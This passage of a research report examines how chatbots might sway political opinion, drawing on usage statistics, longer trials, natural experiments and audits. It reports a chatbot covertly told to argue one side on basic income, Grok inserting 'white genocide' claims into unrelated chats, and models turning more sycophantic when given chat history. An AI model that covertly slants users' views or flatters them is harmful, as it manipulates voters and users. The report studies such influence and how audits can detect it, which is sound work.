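The study could also understate what a determined company might achieve for other reasons. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers gave it to the chatbot as a prompt without retraining the model to persuade. They didn't test biased search results. A company could also slant its chatbot left or right on every subject instead of one, and it would have had years to earn its users' trust, whereas this platform had four weeks. The 0.034 SD figure is an estimate for one cautious instruction on one issue, and nobody has tested these other possibilities together.

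### How often people raise politics

The share of people a political argument can reach through a chatbot depends on how often they talk to chatbots about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in late September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, covers April and May. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets.

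| Conversations | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in the US, April and May 2026 | Politics or public records as the main topic | About 0.5% |
| Claude in the US, late September 2026 | Any link to politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same | Asking whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% |
| Claude in the US, Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
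| The same | Elections or voting | More than 5% |
| Basic income study, August and September 2026 | The midterm elections | 0.7% |
| Public datasets, 2023 to 2025 | Government or public power | 3.9% |

Most of these figures depend more on the definition used than on the month measured. For example, a student who asks for help with an essay on housing policy counts in the broad measure for September, but probably not in the one for spring. The public datasets have a different weakness, because they contain only conversations that people agreed to release or chose to share.

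Most political use is practical. Zu found that people ask for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they state an opinion. In the spring data from Claude, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Specific political issues rarely come up. On the basic income platform, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration, compared with 1.8% about economic problems.

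These low rates are averages over quiet and busy weeks. The share of conversations about elections was about ten times as large on Election Day as in late September. Free Systems found a smaller rise in the spring, when the political share grew by about 20% in eight states with May primaries relative to 22 states that voted later. An effect that fades within a month has little time to fade before the vote if the conversation takes place that day.

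The people reached also differ from the average participant in an experiment. Velez and his colleagues expect those who raise politics to be the most engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That seems right for presidential politics, but Anthropic reports that people were far more likely to want Claude's help making up their minds in less prominent contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. Someone who asks about two candidates for county judge may know nothing else about either. If 4% of voters in such a race ask a chatbot for a recommendation, and its consistent lean toward one candidate switches a quarter of them to that candidate, the margin changes by two percentage points. Because one model applies the same lean to everyone, the effects don't cancel out as those of many separate advisers might.

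Researchers can't read users' beliefs directly from these logs. Zu compared conversations shortly before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Americans' political messages became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, while messages from other countries did not. The amount of political use barely changed. Many Americans probably didn't change their ideology overnight, so the result probably reflects who felt like speaking up and how strongly.

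### Trials that last days or weeks

Longer trials can test whether effects build up with use, but most available ones concern personal advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had neither.

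People's sense of the chatbot's usefulness, competence and closeness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. This fits the British political experiments, where giving the model information about the participant added very little persuasion. But the researchers randomised only the personalisation and everyone had daily conversations, so a change over the five days could also come from answering the same questions every day. Adding a group that answered the questions without using the chatbot would show how much of the change came from repeated answering.

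*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned personal topics to some people and impersonal topics to others, and let the rest choose. Preferences about getting emotional support from AI shifted even among people who had not chosen to seek it. This change in how people feel about using AI could raise the share who later bring it political questions, but it is not evidence about whether their political views would change too.

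These trials also fix the amount of use. Daily reminders to chat guarantee exposure that many people would otherwise never have, so the trials' results belong in the second half of the formula, the effect on the people reached.

### Outages, bans and updates

Sometimes an accident or a government decision changes who can use a chatbot, and researchers can compare the people affected with similar people elsewhere:

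**effect = change among people whose access changed − change among people whose access stayed the same**

This is known as a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Italy offered such a case when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there after a government ban on 31 March 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to study software developers, with France or Portugal for comparison. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizable but short-lived fall in Italian users' output, and evidence that they got round the block using Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Comparing countries in the weeks after the ban would therefore understate the effect of losing ChatGPT.

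Outages are harder to evade because users can't anticipate them. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with fresh news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses outages to examine whether investors who rely on the same model make the same trades. That would resemble interviewer bias, where one interviewer shifts many people's answers in the same direction.

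Outages work well for measuring what people do with a chatbot from hour to hour, but they are much less useful for measuring beliefs. If months of conversations have made someone favour tariffs, she will still favour them while the service is down for an afternoon.

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 was a bigger change, but it came to most countries at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) tests for an abrupt change in political discussion on Reddit at that point, and finds that posts became more polarized in ideology but milder in feeling. The researchers repeated the analysis with three false launch dates, set three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no existing trend, which counts against that month's midterm elections as the cause. But posts may have changed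 because chatbots drafted them. AI-written paragraphs can make their authors look more extreme than they are, so the shift in posts may not reflect a change in people's views.

None of these natural experiments measured belief. Researchers might be able to measure it when one company changes its model, if they were already surveying chatbot users regularly. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A researcher with surveys from before and after could have compared how beliefs changed among Grok's users and among users of other chatbots. Detecting a shift as small as 0.034 SD would have taken about 13,600 people in each group, or perhaps half that with good earlier measurements. News coverage would also have complicated the result, because Grok's users may have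 followed the story more closely than other people.

### What audits can detect

An auditor sends a deployed chatbot test questions and examines the answers. This can reveal an attempt at persuasion long before a survey could. In the basic income study, the chatbot argued its assigned side in an average of 1.21 conversations per person in the covert group and 0.01 in the control group. An auditor who ran 1,000 ordinary conversations with the covert version would have seen about 34 mentions of basic income. Surveys of 2,566 people found an effect on opinions barely distinguishable from zero.

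But the auditor would have to know what to look for. The hidden instruction also depended on the user. The chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, so averaging its slant over all users would have cancelled much of it. Test accounts therefore need assigned opinions, and probably a chat history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) collected about two weeks of people's ordinary chatbot use, averaging 90 queries per person, and tested how models answered with that history available. The tests included explanations of political topics. The added context often made the models more sycophantic, which an audit using only blank accounts would miss.

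Developers also audit their own models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% on its test of political even-handedness. Anthropic has an interest in a high score, but it published the method and questions, so others can repeat the test. It is also working with outside groups on a broader review of how its models handle free expression and politics. Outsiders can check the product people use, but the developer can also inspect the hidden instructions.

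A test of even-handedness measures what a model writes. It doesn't measure what users come to believe, which also depends on who asks, what they already think and how long any change lasts. Suppose an audit finds that a model slants one in five of its answers about abortion. If abortion comes up in 0.04% of conversations, as it did on the basic income platform, those slanted answers appear in 8 of every 100,000 conversations. A model with a much better score could have more influence if its few slanted answers concerned a local ballot measure and thousands of undecided voters asked about it in the same week. Balanced answers can also change opinions. A fair summary of the evidence on tariffs may move a person who had heard only one side, which most people would consider learning.

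Repeated audits could show when a model's answers changed, which surveys of users don't. If outsiders asked several chatbots the same political questions every week, and a survey followed the users of each, researchers could see when one model's answers suddenly became slanted. They could then check whether its users' opinions moved in the following weeks, compared with those of the other chatbots' users.
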